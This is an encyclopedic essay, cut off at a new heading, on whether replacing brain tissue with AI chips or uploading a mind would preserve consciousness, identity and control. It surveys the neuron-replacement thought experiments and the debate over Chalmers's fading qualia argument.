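# Losing consciousness by replacing brain function with AI components

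## What could be lost: experience, identity and control

Engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways for computers to take over some or all of a person's thinking. These include replacing brain tissue with electronic parts, connecting the brain to an AI system that does some of its work, and scanning a whole brain and running the result on a computer. People who want this mostly hope to live longer or to keep up with machines that think faster than they do. But a person could come out of the process talking and acting as before, yet have lost her experience, her identity or her control over what she does. No one can do any of this to a whole human brain today, so the debate relies largely on thought experiments, which philosophers have proposed since at least 1980.

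A hypothetical patient, Ruth, has neurons that are slowly dying. A surgeon first fits a chip that takes over from a damaged patch of her visual cortex. Over the next few years she accepts more chips, for hearing, then memory, then speech and planning, until hardly any of her original brain tissue is still in use. After each operation the doctors ask how she is. She recognises her children, talks normally and says she feels fine.

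She may be fine, but she would say "I feel fine" whether or not she felt anything. The engineers designed the chips to send out the same signals as the cells they replace, including those that move her lips.

### Terms

A being is *phenomenally conscious* ("conscious" for short) if it has any experiences or, in the usual phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, counts sensing, feeling and thinking among such experiences. There is something it is like to have a tooth drilled, but there is normally nothing it is like to be under a deep general anaesthetic. People also use "conscious" in a different sense, to mean awake and responsive, which a nurse can check by asking a patient what day it is.

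*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experiences, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. A driver who cannot tell red from green lacks the usual experience of those colours, but he still stops at the lights because he knows that the top one means stop. Ruth might likewise keep some experiences and lose others, or have less vivid ones.

The *substrate* of a mind is the physical material and structure that realises it. Ruth's is neurons at first and silicon later. Sebastian Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023) gives the example of the sentence "Roses are red", which carries the same information in ink, in sound or in flashes of Morse code. Much of the disagreement is about whether a mind resembles a sentence in this respect.

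*Functional organisation* is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, regardless of what the system is made of. Chalmers (1995) explains in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that specifying it requires a list of components, the possible states of each, and two sets of rules. One set determines how each component's state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and the other determines the outputs. For example, a staircase light can have a two-position switch at each end of the stairs, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. An electrician could build this with copper wire or radio signals, and a plumber could build something similar with pipes and valves.

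Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. The wired staircase light and the radio one are isomorphs when their switches are in the same positions. Chalmers adds the condition about states because a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of a waking one. By "fine enough" he means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means the level of neurons. At a very coarse level, a brain is only two hemispheres affecting each other, and a match at that level would be trivial. Giving the same answers is not enough either, since an accountant and a pocket calculator can agree on every sum and work quite differently inside.

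### Three losses

Suppose first that the chips work perfectly, but at some point in the series of operations Ruth stops having experiences. Philosophers call a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing a "zombie". Susan Schneider describes this danger in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from her book *Artificial You*. If AI cannot be conscious, she writes, then replacing the parts of your brain responsible for consciousness with a microchip would turn you into "a nonconscious simulacrum of your earlier self". Nothing else would have to change. Ruth's body could live in the same house, and her old tastes and plans could still determine what it does, with no outside system controlling it.

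Whether someone remains the same person after their brain function is replaced may be a separate question from whether they remain conscious. Anaesthesia gives some reason to think so, since a patient who has no experiences during surgery is still the same person. But that loss is temporary. Chalmers thinks that if he permanently lost the capacity for consciousness, he would arguably no longer exist. On his view, a person ends when their experience ends for good, but experience could continue after that person has ceased to exist.

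Experience could instead continue but belong to someone else. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider retells in the Nautilus excerpt, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour. He pays a company to scan his brain and load its configuration into an android, expecting to get up from the scanner in a new body. When the scan finishes, he is still in his old body and still ill. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and he goes to a colony on the moon to live out his days. There are now two conscious beings, each able to make his own decisions, and the android's good health does not help Sullivan. If the scanner had destroyed his brain, the android would have reported a complete success, and Sullivan would not have been there to contradict it.

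Chalmers splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be him. He points out that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him would be his functional isomorph and would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed him and spared the duplicate, he would be dead. So even a proof that functional isomorphs are always conscious would leave the question of identity open.

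According to psychological theories of personal identity, a person survives through continuity of memory and other mental states, so she could in principle move to silicon. According to biological theories, she survives only as long as a brain or organism does. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec defends a strong psychological view he calls "pattern identity", in which a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view and 17% a biological one, while the rest held other positions or were undecided. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned toward calling that survival and 31% toward calling it death.

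Gäb doubts that any of these theories captures what people care about. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his. If he looks at a flower, you see the same flower and feel exactly what he feels, but each experience still belongs to the person having it. He calls this quality "mineness", and he wants to know whether an upload's experiences would be his in that sense. The upload would remember his past and claim to be him, but he doesn't think any existing theory could settle whether it was right.

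A person can lose control of her words and movements while keeping her experience and identity. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, imagines a patient whose doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Searle's patient is also losing some of her experience. Suppose instead that Ruth's sight, hearing, memories and feelings are intact, but she has an implant with its own program, which takes in the scene around her and selects her words and movements. She is conscious and she is still Ruth, but she finds out what she is going to say when she hears it. Whether this could happen with chips that only copy neurons is disputed, because it is unclear where in such a system her protest would take place. Describing the case doesn't raise this problem if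 the implant runs its own program.

These outcomes all look the same to the doctors, but they are very different for the patient. The zombie feels nothing, the copy may be content and mistaken about who it is, and only the passenger could be horrified by what has happened.

### Replacing, adding and copying

People who discuss "merging with machines" often fail to distinguish between procedures that do different things to the brain. Moravec described versions of all of them in one essay.

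In his replacement procedure, a robot surgeon writes a program that models a clump of about 100 neurons, checks it against the living cells, connects it in their place and removes them. It repeats this for the whole brain while the patient is awake. Occasionally it combines several simulations into "a single equivalent but more efficient program". After that step, the machine may no longer be a functional isomorph of the brain at the level of neurons, so an argument that isomorphs keep their experiences would not obviously apply to it.

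Adding a computer to the brain leaves the thinking tissue in place. Moravec suggests cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and connecting both cut ends to an external computer. At first the computer only passes messages between the hemispheres and monitors them. Then it learns to produce similar messages and inserts its own, and as the brain declines with age, it takes over the lost functions. He finds a gentler version in Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, where an old woman with advancing senility keeps writing computer routines to replace the abilities she is losing. No one operates on her brain, but it does a shrinking share of her thinking.

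Copying works on the whole brain at once. Chalmers describes a form that destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze it, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load this information into a computer model.

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Nicholas Agar (2011) uses "uploading" to mean moving a person's psychology to a computer, either by a single copy or as the end of gradual replacement. The gradual case includes a "decisive event", which makes electronic circuits rather than the biological brain the main vehicle of the person's psychology. Agar concedes that this event may have no sharp date and may stretch over several operations. Ruth could pass it without anyone noticing when, and so, presumably, could someone with an added system that did a little more each year.

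Copying and gradual replacement carry different risks. Copying immediately puts identity in doubt, because a scan that spared the original would leave two beings with a claim to be the same person. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) reports that people commonly think gradual replacement avoids this problem, but rejects that conclusion. Chalmers sees reasons both to think a person would survive uploading and to doubt it. If surgeons replaced 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months, it would be hard to name the month in which he died. If they instead made a digital copy and left him alive, the copy would seem to be someone else, and it is puzzling how killing him could have made the copy him. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

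Both replacement and copying also depend on whether the new hardware supports experience. With an added system, that question arises only once the system takes over work that the person's experience depended on. Until then, the more pressing question is how much of what she thinks and does still comes from her.

### Strong and weak AI

The terms *strong AI* and *weak AI*, used in the dispute about hardware, come from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He defined strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things, and weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. He rejected strong AI but did not object to weak AI. Searle was writing mainly about understanding, whereas Agar applies the terms to consciousness. Agar's version of weak AI also includes the claim that a computer can simulate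 thought but that this is not thinking, just as a simulated volcano does not erupt.

Weak AI could be true even if a program outdid every human at every task, because neither weak nor strong AI is a claim about how capable computers can become. Someone who rejects strong AI can also accept that something other than neurons could think. Searle allowed that other machines might think if they had causal powers equal to the brain's, but he argued that running a program does not give a machine those powers.

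Agar compares uploading that preserves consciousness to an operation under general anaesthetic, after which the patient regains consciousness, and uploading that ends it to a gunshot to the head. He uses this comparison in an argument he calls Searle's Wager, that uploading is imprudent as long as there is a real chance that it ends consciousness.

### From Moravec to the Merge

In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) wanted conversion so that people could compete with machines, which he expected to overtake them. He saw little point in a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough because it would still leave people with slow neurons, and that a robot body would not help if it housed the same brain.

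The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the idea and predicted dates for it. He expected computers to match human thought by 2029, and people to replace more and more of the brain with electronics that did each job better, until the whole mind was electronic.

Replacing brain function with AI components was long a topic for futurists and philosophers of mind, but companies have since made it a business plan. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has said that people can avoid becoming outmoded through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Ashlee Vance's *The Merge* describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident. In January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads with electrodes into his motor cortex, which let him move a cursor by thinking. *AI visionary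 Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Alexei Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Neuralink had implanted chips in roughly a dozen people by September 2026. Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil advises, aims to reach the brain with nanoparticles from a nasal spray and is still experimenting on mice.

AI developers have started to invest in the same field. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was backing a laboratory whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the funding round was about $250 million.

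In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026) describes what she expects from a headband that needs no surgery. A model would turn her half-formed thoughts into instructions for an AI agent. For example, if she briefly recalled what she wanted to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day while she was making coffee, the agent would start updating a plot it predicted she might want to show him.

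So far, Arbaugh has gained control. His implant reads signals that his paralysed body could no longer use, and it does none of his reasoning. Subsense and Bashkansky's company also plan to add to the brain rather than replace it. Replacing the tissue that does the thinking remains hypothetical, and the arguments about what it would do to Ruth depend on how one imagines the operation.

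## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron: the thought experiments

Philosophers argue most about the slowest version of the operation, in which a surgeon replaces one neuron at a time with a substitute that does exactly what the old cell did.

### What a substitute neuron does

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly as chemicals that those cells release at points of contact called synapses. Whether it fires an electrical pulse depends on the signals it has recently received and on its own condition. When it fires, it releases chemicals onto the next cells.

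Chalmers describes a chip that could replace a neuron. Tiny sensors called transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and devices called effectors convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs for the neighbouring cells. If a surgeon also replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate over a digital connection. As the replaced region grows, only the chips at its edge still need transducers and effectors. Once no neurons are left, these devices connect the chips to the body. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces those too.

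The chip has to copy how the neuron changes with use as well as its next pulse. Connections between neurons get stronger or weaker with use, and chips that ignored this might leave a person able to hold a normal conversation but unable to remember it a few hours later. The engineers therefore need the cell's whole rule, which can be written as s_i(t+1) = f_i(s(t), x(t)). Here s_i is the state of cell i, s(t) is the state of all the cells at time t, x(t) is the input from the senses at that time, and f_i is the rule that determines the cell's next state. The chip's states are voltages in silicon, but they correspond to the cell's states and follow the same f_i. The chip must also produce its outputs by the same rule as the cell.

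It follows that Ruth behaves as she would have done without the chip. Compare her brain after the operation with the same brain if the surgeon had left it alone. The two start in corresponding states. If they correspond at one moment and receive the same input, the rules put them in corresponding states at the next moment, and so on indefinitely. The same commands therefore reach the muscles of her mouth. (Real neurons are noisy, so strictly the two brains would share the same probabilities of firing, not the same pulses.)

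The philosopher stipulates that the chip follows the same rule as the cell it replaces, so Ruth's unchanged behavior is an assumption rather than an experimental finding. If she starts slurring her words, the chip did not fit the description. This leaves open whether any real chip could fit it.

### From Pylyshyn to Moravec

The neuron-replacement scenario entered the debate as an objection to Searle's Chinese room argument. In his 1980 paper, Searle imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wanted to refute functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. He used the argument to claim that a thinking machine must have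 the brain's causal powers.

The same journal issue carried a reply by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), *The 'causal power' of machines*. He imagined replacing more and more of your brain cells with chips that keep each cell's input-output function. If Searle was right, he wrote, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this an astonishing thing to believe. He asked whether neurons, proteins or atoms were supposed to matter, and whether one could test for meaning by titrating brain tissue. His subject was meaning rather than felt experience, so on the view he was attacking, Ruth could say her daughter's name without referring to anyone.

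Searle answered that he had never claimed to prove that chips couldn't have thoughts. He said that experiments could test whether silicon could repair a damaged brain and keep its mental powers, but that questioning the patient could not be the test. He denied only that running the right program guaranteed success.

The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a different case in the same issue, in which a coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing and a demon makes up for it by stimulating each neuron as if the others had fired. Searle replied that her neurons still had the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon". He could say this only because she still had her neurons. Steven Savitt returned to the demon in a 1982 commentary, "Searle's demon and the brain simulator", which Chalmers lists among the early discussions of neural replacement. The title also refers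 to an objection Searle had rejected in 1980, that a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese.

Tom Cuda used a neural replacement thought experiment in 1985 to argue that consciousness doesn't need neurons. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel trace the standard argument for that conclusion to Cuda and Chalmers. Chalmers argues that there is no plausible way for experience to disappear as neurons are replaced in a series of small steps.

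Moravec wanted people to have the operation. In his 1986 essay he told readers that they could treat his proposals as thought experiments, but he considered them "real, highly desirable, possibilities" and any metaphysical insight they offered a bonus. His book *Mind Children* (1988) made the procedure widely known. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a robot surgeon whose hand branches into finer and finer fingers, ending in billions of tips, with sensors that measure the electrical and chemical activity of the exposed cells. A separate computer runs the simulation that takes over from those cells, whereas Chalmers puts a chip where each cell was.

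The patient also gets a button for switching briefly to the simulation, to compare it with the original tissue. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted this as part of one of the book's "more horrific passages". The button would be a good test of the engineering, because a patient who suddenly garbled her words would know that something was wrong. It would be a poor test of whether her experience had changed, because if the simulation is accurate, she will report that everything seems the same even if it doesn't.

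### Searle's three outcomes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used a version of the story to argue against the idea that having a mind is a matter of behaviour. He had been telling it in lectures for years, called it "something of an old chestnut", and did not know who had thought of it first. His patient's history is much like Ruth's. The patient first gets chips for her failing sight and ends up with so many that she can hear them rattle when she shakes her head. Searle described three ways this could turn out.

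Her mental life might continue as before if the chips reproduce the brain's power to cause experiences as well as its inputs and outputs. She would then still say "red" because she sees red. Searle accepted that nobody could rule this out by reflection alone, but he thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. This is much more dismissive than his reply to Pylyshyn.

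The patient's experience might instead shrink to nothing while her behaviour stays normal. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her voice report a red object. The chips reproduce the inputs and outputs without the experiences that used to come between them. Searle suggested that this might happen if consciousness depends on particular regions, perhaps the reticular formation, a brainstem network involved in wakefulness. Those regions could decay while the chips took over the input-output functions of the whole nervous system.

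Finally, her experience might continue while her body slowly becomes paralysed. The chips keep her heart and lungs going, and she hears the doctors say that she is obviously brain dead and that they might as well unplug her. Here the causes of experience are intact, but the route from her intentions to her muscles has failed. Searle pointed out that the story doesn't need chips, since cutting the motor nerves would do the same thing. He cited Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can leave a fully conscious person paralysed. Doctors have also misjudged real patients in much the way he imagined. *Can they Feel?* (Graham, 2018) explains that a minority of patients who are awake but completely unresponsive at the bedside can show through brain imaging that they are aware.

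From these cases Searle derived a "principle of the independence of consciousness and behavior", according to which either can exist without the other. He claimed that behaviour is no part of what experience *is*, though he held that in an ordinary brain experience helps to turn what a person perceives into what she does.

Real cases of paralysis are good evidence for half of this principle, that experience can continue without behaviour. But they have little bearing on the replacement procedure, and Chalmers sets them aside, because a patient who stops moving is no longer a functional isomorph of her former self. Searle offered only imagined cases for the other half, that behaviour can be complete and normal without any experience.

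### Where the horror would be

Suppose half of Ruth's neurons are now chips, and she is like Searle's horrified patient. She believes she is going blind, wants to cry out and is amazed that she can't. With her original brain she would have been calmly looking at a red object, so something about her must explain the difference.

The remaining neurons can't be producing the horror by themselves, because the chips send them the same signals as the old cells did, so they behave exactly as they would have without the surgery. The chips can't be producing it by themselves either, since Searle assumes they cause no mental states. Chalmers concludes that there is "simply no room in the system for any new beliefs". Neurons and chips could still somehow produce the horror together, although no cell or chip behaves any differently. The same pattern of activity would then be calm in neurons alone and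 panic in a mixture of neurons and chips. Chalmers thinks that only "the most arbitrary and capricious of rules" could connect beliefs to brains in this way.

Someone who believes in a non-physical soul could accept that the soul panics while the brain keeps up a normal conversation. Searle could not, because he believed that brains cause minds. He could object that Chalmers assumes too much, since part of their disagreement is whether organisation determines what a person believes. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain Ruth's panic. If silicon contributes nothing to the mind, one would expect Ruth to have fewer thoughts after each operation, and it is hard to see where she would get a new and frightening one.

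The objection depends on how closely the chips copy the brain, and Searle describes this in two ways. He starts with chips that patch a failing cortex, but when he explains how the outcome is possible, he has them duplicating the inputs and outputs of the whole nervous system, with "remnants" of the brain left over. Suppose a surgeon gives Ruth a device that takes in what her eyes see and controls her mouth, and leaves part of her cortex alive but cut off from her muscles. That cortex could enter states that her original brain was never in, and one of them could be horror. Chalmers's objection doesn't apply to this case, because the whole system is no longer organised as her brain was. So someone could be horrified and unable to show it if a device takes over from a brain that is still working, but this is very hard to make sense of if the chips only replace neurons.

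So if Ruth's experience did shrink under exact replacement, she presumably wouldn't notice. Mallah describes what this might be like in *The partial brain thought experiment*. He removes parts of a brain without replacing them, but supplies the remaining parts with exactly the signals they would have received. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68 and notes that it didn't need to carry the one. A partial brain might have only the first digits, 2 and 4 making 6, and still judge that it had done the whole sum and carried nothing. Likewise, a brain without its visual areas would believe it could see if the areas that form beliefs about experience remained. Mallah argues that consciousness in such a brain would become more and more partial, and that the brain could not detect the loss.

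He is a functionalist and does not think working chips are like missing tissue. But he points out that an opponent could claim they are, by holding that only the biological part of a half-replaced brain is conscious. This version of Searle's shrinking mind needs no new beliefs, so it avoids the problem of finding room for them. But it requires Ruth to be badly wrong about her own experience while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers finds implausible.

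### What the scenario can establish

The story gives some reason to think that "she behaves normally" and "she has experiences" do not mean the same thing. Chalmers finds it hard to deny that a functional isomorph without experience is conceivable, but he distinguishes what is conceivable from what could happen under the actual laws of nature. He says we can make sense of a world without relativity, and that this is no evidence against Einstein's theory. Searle offered his three outcomes only as logical possibilities, but Ruth needs to know what the chips would do to her in the actual world.

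Searle asked his readers to take the first-person view and consider, "What would it be like for me?" The shrinking mind seems easy to imagine this way mainly because the reader imagines noticing it. But halfway through the replacement, Ruth would believe that she was having an ordinary day, which leaves the reader much less to imagine.

Ruth's unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the chips preserve consciousness either, because the philosopher stipulated it. Searle said he was sure his dog was conscious partly because of how it behaved, and partly because he could see that its eyes, ears and skin produced that behaviour in much the way his own did. Each operation preserves Ruth's behaviour but makes its causes less like those in other people. Whether that weakens the case that she is conscious depends on which similarities matter, and we can't learn that from the scenario.

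Perhaps no chip can do everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel think that recent critics of the replacement argument (Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block) have convincingly shown that a different material is unlikely to duplicate human cognition precisely. Pober and Schwitzgebel don't think this rules out consciousness in other materials, since an alien or a machine might have experiences quite unlike ours. But that possibility wouldn't help Ruth much, because she agreed to the operations to keep the experiences she already had.

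## The fading qualia argument and its critics

Chalmers thinks that Ruth would keep all her experiences if the chips were exact. Otherwise, he argues, a conscious person could think clearly but be wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing, which he finds very hard to believe. Philosophers call this the fading qualia argument. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes it as perhaps the strongest case for the view that consciousness doesn't require any particular material, and then tries to rebut it.

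### Organisational invariance

Chalmers argues for a principle he calls organisational invariance, that every functional isomorph of a conscious being has experiences just like that being's own. On this view, if coffee tastes bitter to Ruth, it tastes just as bitter to her functional isomorph in silicon.

The principle concerns only the actual laws of nature, so it is compatible with Chalmers's view that an isomorph without experience is conceivable. He calls his position "nonreductive functionalism" because it leaves open the possibility that experience is something more than organisation, connected to it by the laws of nature.

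The principle also doesn't imply that anyone could build an isomorph out of silicon. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle could be true without applying to Ruth. Mogensen points out that someone could accept it and still believe that only systems of neurons, glia and the like are ever conscious.

Earlier debate about the principle had mostly been an exchange of intuitions. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to do the jobs of neurons, and thought it bizarre to suppose this would produce a group mind. Searle said much the same about water pipes. Chalmers replied that it seems just as bizarre for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, even though they do. He wanted a case in which denying that an isomorph is conscious would have a more definite drawback.

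### From Dave to Robot

Dave is at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. (Chalmers gave himself this part, and later writers call him Dave.) Robot is his functional isomorph, with a silicon chip for every neuron, and is watching the same game. It cheers when Dave would cheer and complains about its head when he would. The argument starts by supposing that Robot experiences nothing, and tries to show that this can't be right:

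1. Robot has the same fine-grained functional organisation as Dave but has no experiences. (This is the assumption to refute.)
2. Between Dave and Robot there is a series of systems, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them are functional isomorphs of Dave.
3. Along the series, experience either vanishes in a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish in a single step.
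5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle is a system, Joe, who is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
6. No conscious, rational being whose mind is working normally could be that wrong.
7. So the assumption is false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers rejects a sudden disappearance partly because any point for it would be arbitrary. He sees no reason why a vivid experience should end when 50% of the neurons are left rather than 25%. One could even replace the critical neuron a few molecules at a time, and at some point swapping a handful of them would end the whole experience of a basketball game. He also argues that in all the fundamental laws he knows of, one quantity depends on another continuously, so a law that took experience from full to nothing in one step would be unlike any of them.

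The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually along the series. Joe, who is about halfway along, exclaims about the bright uniforms just as Dave does. But if his experience has faded, he may see only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about noise when he hears only a distant rumble, and about a headache when he feels only a twinge. If a person's beliefs depend on how his cognitive system works, Joe also believes everything he says and cannot find out that he is wrong.

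When people lose experience gradually, for instance while falling asleep, they also function differently, and they don't normally believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe can still distinguish shades of red as finely as Dave and reasons just as well. Chalmers concludes that it is much more reasonable to think Joe's experiences are as rich as Dave's. If experience doesn't fade along the way, Robot is conscious too.

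Chalmers doesn't call this a proof. An opponent can accept Joe's enormous mistake or a sudden disappearance, and Chalmers only wants to show that either is hard to accept. He also extends the reasoning to a case where tiny people replace the neurons instead of chips, and their jobs are then combined until a single clerk does all the work by updating written records. Chalmers holds that if the causal organisation survives, this system would have Dave's experiences, though the clerk himself would not. Someone who finds that incredible has a reason to examine the premises more closely.

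### Objections to the series

Some people dismiss the series as science fiction. Chalmers answers that it only has to be possible in principle. Chips too big to fit inside a skull, for example, would be an engineering problem, and it is hard to see why that should affect whether organisation determines experience. Others suspect that no computer could calculate what a neuron does. If they are right, the silicon Robot is impossible, but Chalmers could keep his principle.

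The series also resembles the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so it seems that a single grain must be a heap too. Chalmers denies that he is reasoning this way. He doesn't assume that one more chip can never make the difference between a little experience and none. He allows for a range of cases in between, and rejects them because someone like Joe would be so badly mistaken about his own experience. That defence seems fair, but the comparison with heaps matters for Mogensen's reply.

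### Could experience stop all at once?

Block believes that consciousness depends on biology, but he agrees with Chalmers that one neuron couldn't make the difference. He explains in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that brains do everything through circuits of many neurons acting together. He knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which destroying a single neuron has massive effects.

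Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question whether small causes must have small effects here. A smooth law can still lead to a collapse. Mogensen reports the equation they use as an illustration:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H is how vivid the person's experience is, and L falls as neurons stop being active. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. The stable level above zero satisfies H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. When L is 0, vividness settles at 1. As L falls towards −0.25, vividness declines only to about 0.71. Below that, the square root has no real value, and vividness can settle only at zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid.

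Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness follows an equation like this. Even if it did, H would pass through all the values between 0.71 and zero as it fell, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether that would be fast or slow in any ordinary sense. Chalmers similarly says of nonlinear systems in general that if there are intermediate values, there is fading, and someone is in Joe's position for as long as it lasts.

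Chalmers has another objection to the idea that consciousness would disappear suddenly. If one neuron made all the difference, switching back and forth between it and its chip would make a whole field of experience blink on and off. Mogensen finds this less absurd than it sounds, because there is some evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If so, one would expect people not to notice the gaps, because they are not conscious during them.

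### Should anyone trust Joe?

Block mainly objects to the claim that a rational being couldn't be as wrong as Joe. Chalmers says that Joe has "no functional pathology", since he is isomorphic to Dave. But an experience of pink normally leads a person to judge that she is seeing pink, whereas Joe's leads him to judge that he is seeing bright red. Block asks why that isn't a malfunction. Joe does function normally if this means only that causes and effects follow the same pattern in him as in Dave, regardless of what he feels. But Block sees no neutral reason to prefer this definition, which is natural for someone who already accepts the disputed view that organisation is what matters.

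Some real patients are badly wrong about themselves. Some stroke patients who are paralysed on one side insist that they are moving an arm when they can see that it is still, a condition called anosognosia. Others are blind and deny it. Chalmers replies that such patients aren't fully rational and that people with impaired reasoning can believe anything, whereas Joe is perfectly sensible in conversation. Block concedes that the paralysed patients are irrational in one respect, since they try to walk and fall over. But he thinks that reasoning and introspection depend on different mechanisms, and that introspection could fail while a person went on reasoning well. He says one has to "leave the armchair" and study the mechanisms to find out whether this can happen. Block is harsher about the philosopher Michael Tye's version of the argument, in which Block counted ten uses of "plausible" and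 related words.

Block illustrates his point with a theory he doesn't take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. If this were true, microtubules would have played a part in every accurate report anyone has made about an experience. Joe has lost many of his microtubules, so it would not be very surprising if his reports were wrong, and his case would not be evidence against the theory. Chalmers's rule, that rational people know their own experience, is based on observations of people with whole brains, so it may not hold for Joe.

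In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that the argument is meant to persuade people who doubt whether silicon can be conscious. Such a doubter doesn't believe Robot, which has no neurons left, when it says it is having vivid experiences. If she did, she wouldn't need an argument. She should be just as doubtful about a system with one neuron left, or two. But she trusts Dave, who has all his neurons, so she has to decide where along the series to start believing what she hears. She could extend her trust in Dave towards Robot, or her distrust of Robot towards Dave, and Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't clear which is better. Chalmers's argument requires her to trust Joe, the partly silicon system whose qualia would be fading, wherever he falls in the series.

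Even if genuine introspection is never wrong, the doubter can still ask whether Joe is introspecting or, like Robot, only producing the right words.

Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake would come about. Suppose, to oversimplify, that one part of the brain does all the introspecting. It sends a query to the visual cortex and gets back a signal that there is an experience of red. If a surgeon has replaced Ruth's visual cortex with chips that exactly reproduce its outputs, the chips will return the same signal, and she will report vivid red, whether or not she still experiences it.

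Chalmers has a reason to treat Joe and Robot differently. If Robot experiences nothing, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe is conscious, and the conscious people we know can generally tell a bright colour from a dull one if they are sane and paying attention. Mogensen thinks this premise needs firmer support, but he too finds Joe's condition "intuitively bizarre", and he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

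Still, Joe would be unlike anyone we know whether or not his experience had faded, because half his brain is silicon. Schwitzgebel's story explains why Joe would call his experience vivid even if it had faded, which makes his report weak evidence. The story doesn't show that his experience has faded. Schwitzgebel admits that it would be more elegant if Dave, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct, but the doubter suspects that nature isn't elegant in this respect.

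### Less experience, equally vivid

Block and Schwitzgebel defend the possibility that Joe is wrong. Another way to resist Chalmers is to deny that Joe's experience would be dim. In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) argues that if someone duplicated a brain exactly, there would be two experiences, even though they felt the same. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two. He also argues that a system that has unreliable components, or does some of its work in parallel, can have a fractional number of experiences.

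On this view, Joe sees the same bright red as Dave, but there is less of the experience. His headache is just as intense, but there is less of it in the sense that there is less pain in a room where one person has a headache than in a room where two people do. Joe would then be right when he says that the uniforms look bright red to him.

Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't say enough about what happens in the rest of the series. If each new chip reduces the quantity of experience but preserves its quality, then Robot still has some experience, and Chalmers was right that it is conscious. If the quantity reaches zero with the last chip, a vivid experience vanishes in a single step, which Chalmers rejects for reasons Bostrom doesn't dispute. Even if the last chip removes only a billionth of an experience, the change is still from bright red to nothing, because that billionth would look just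 as bright as Dave's original experience.

### Neither conscious nor unconscious

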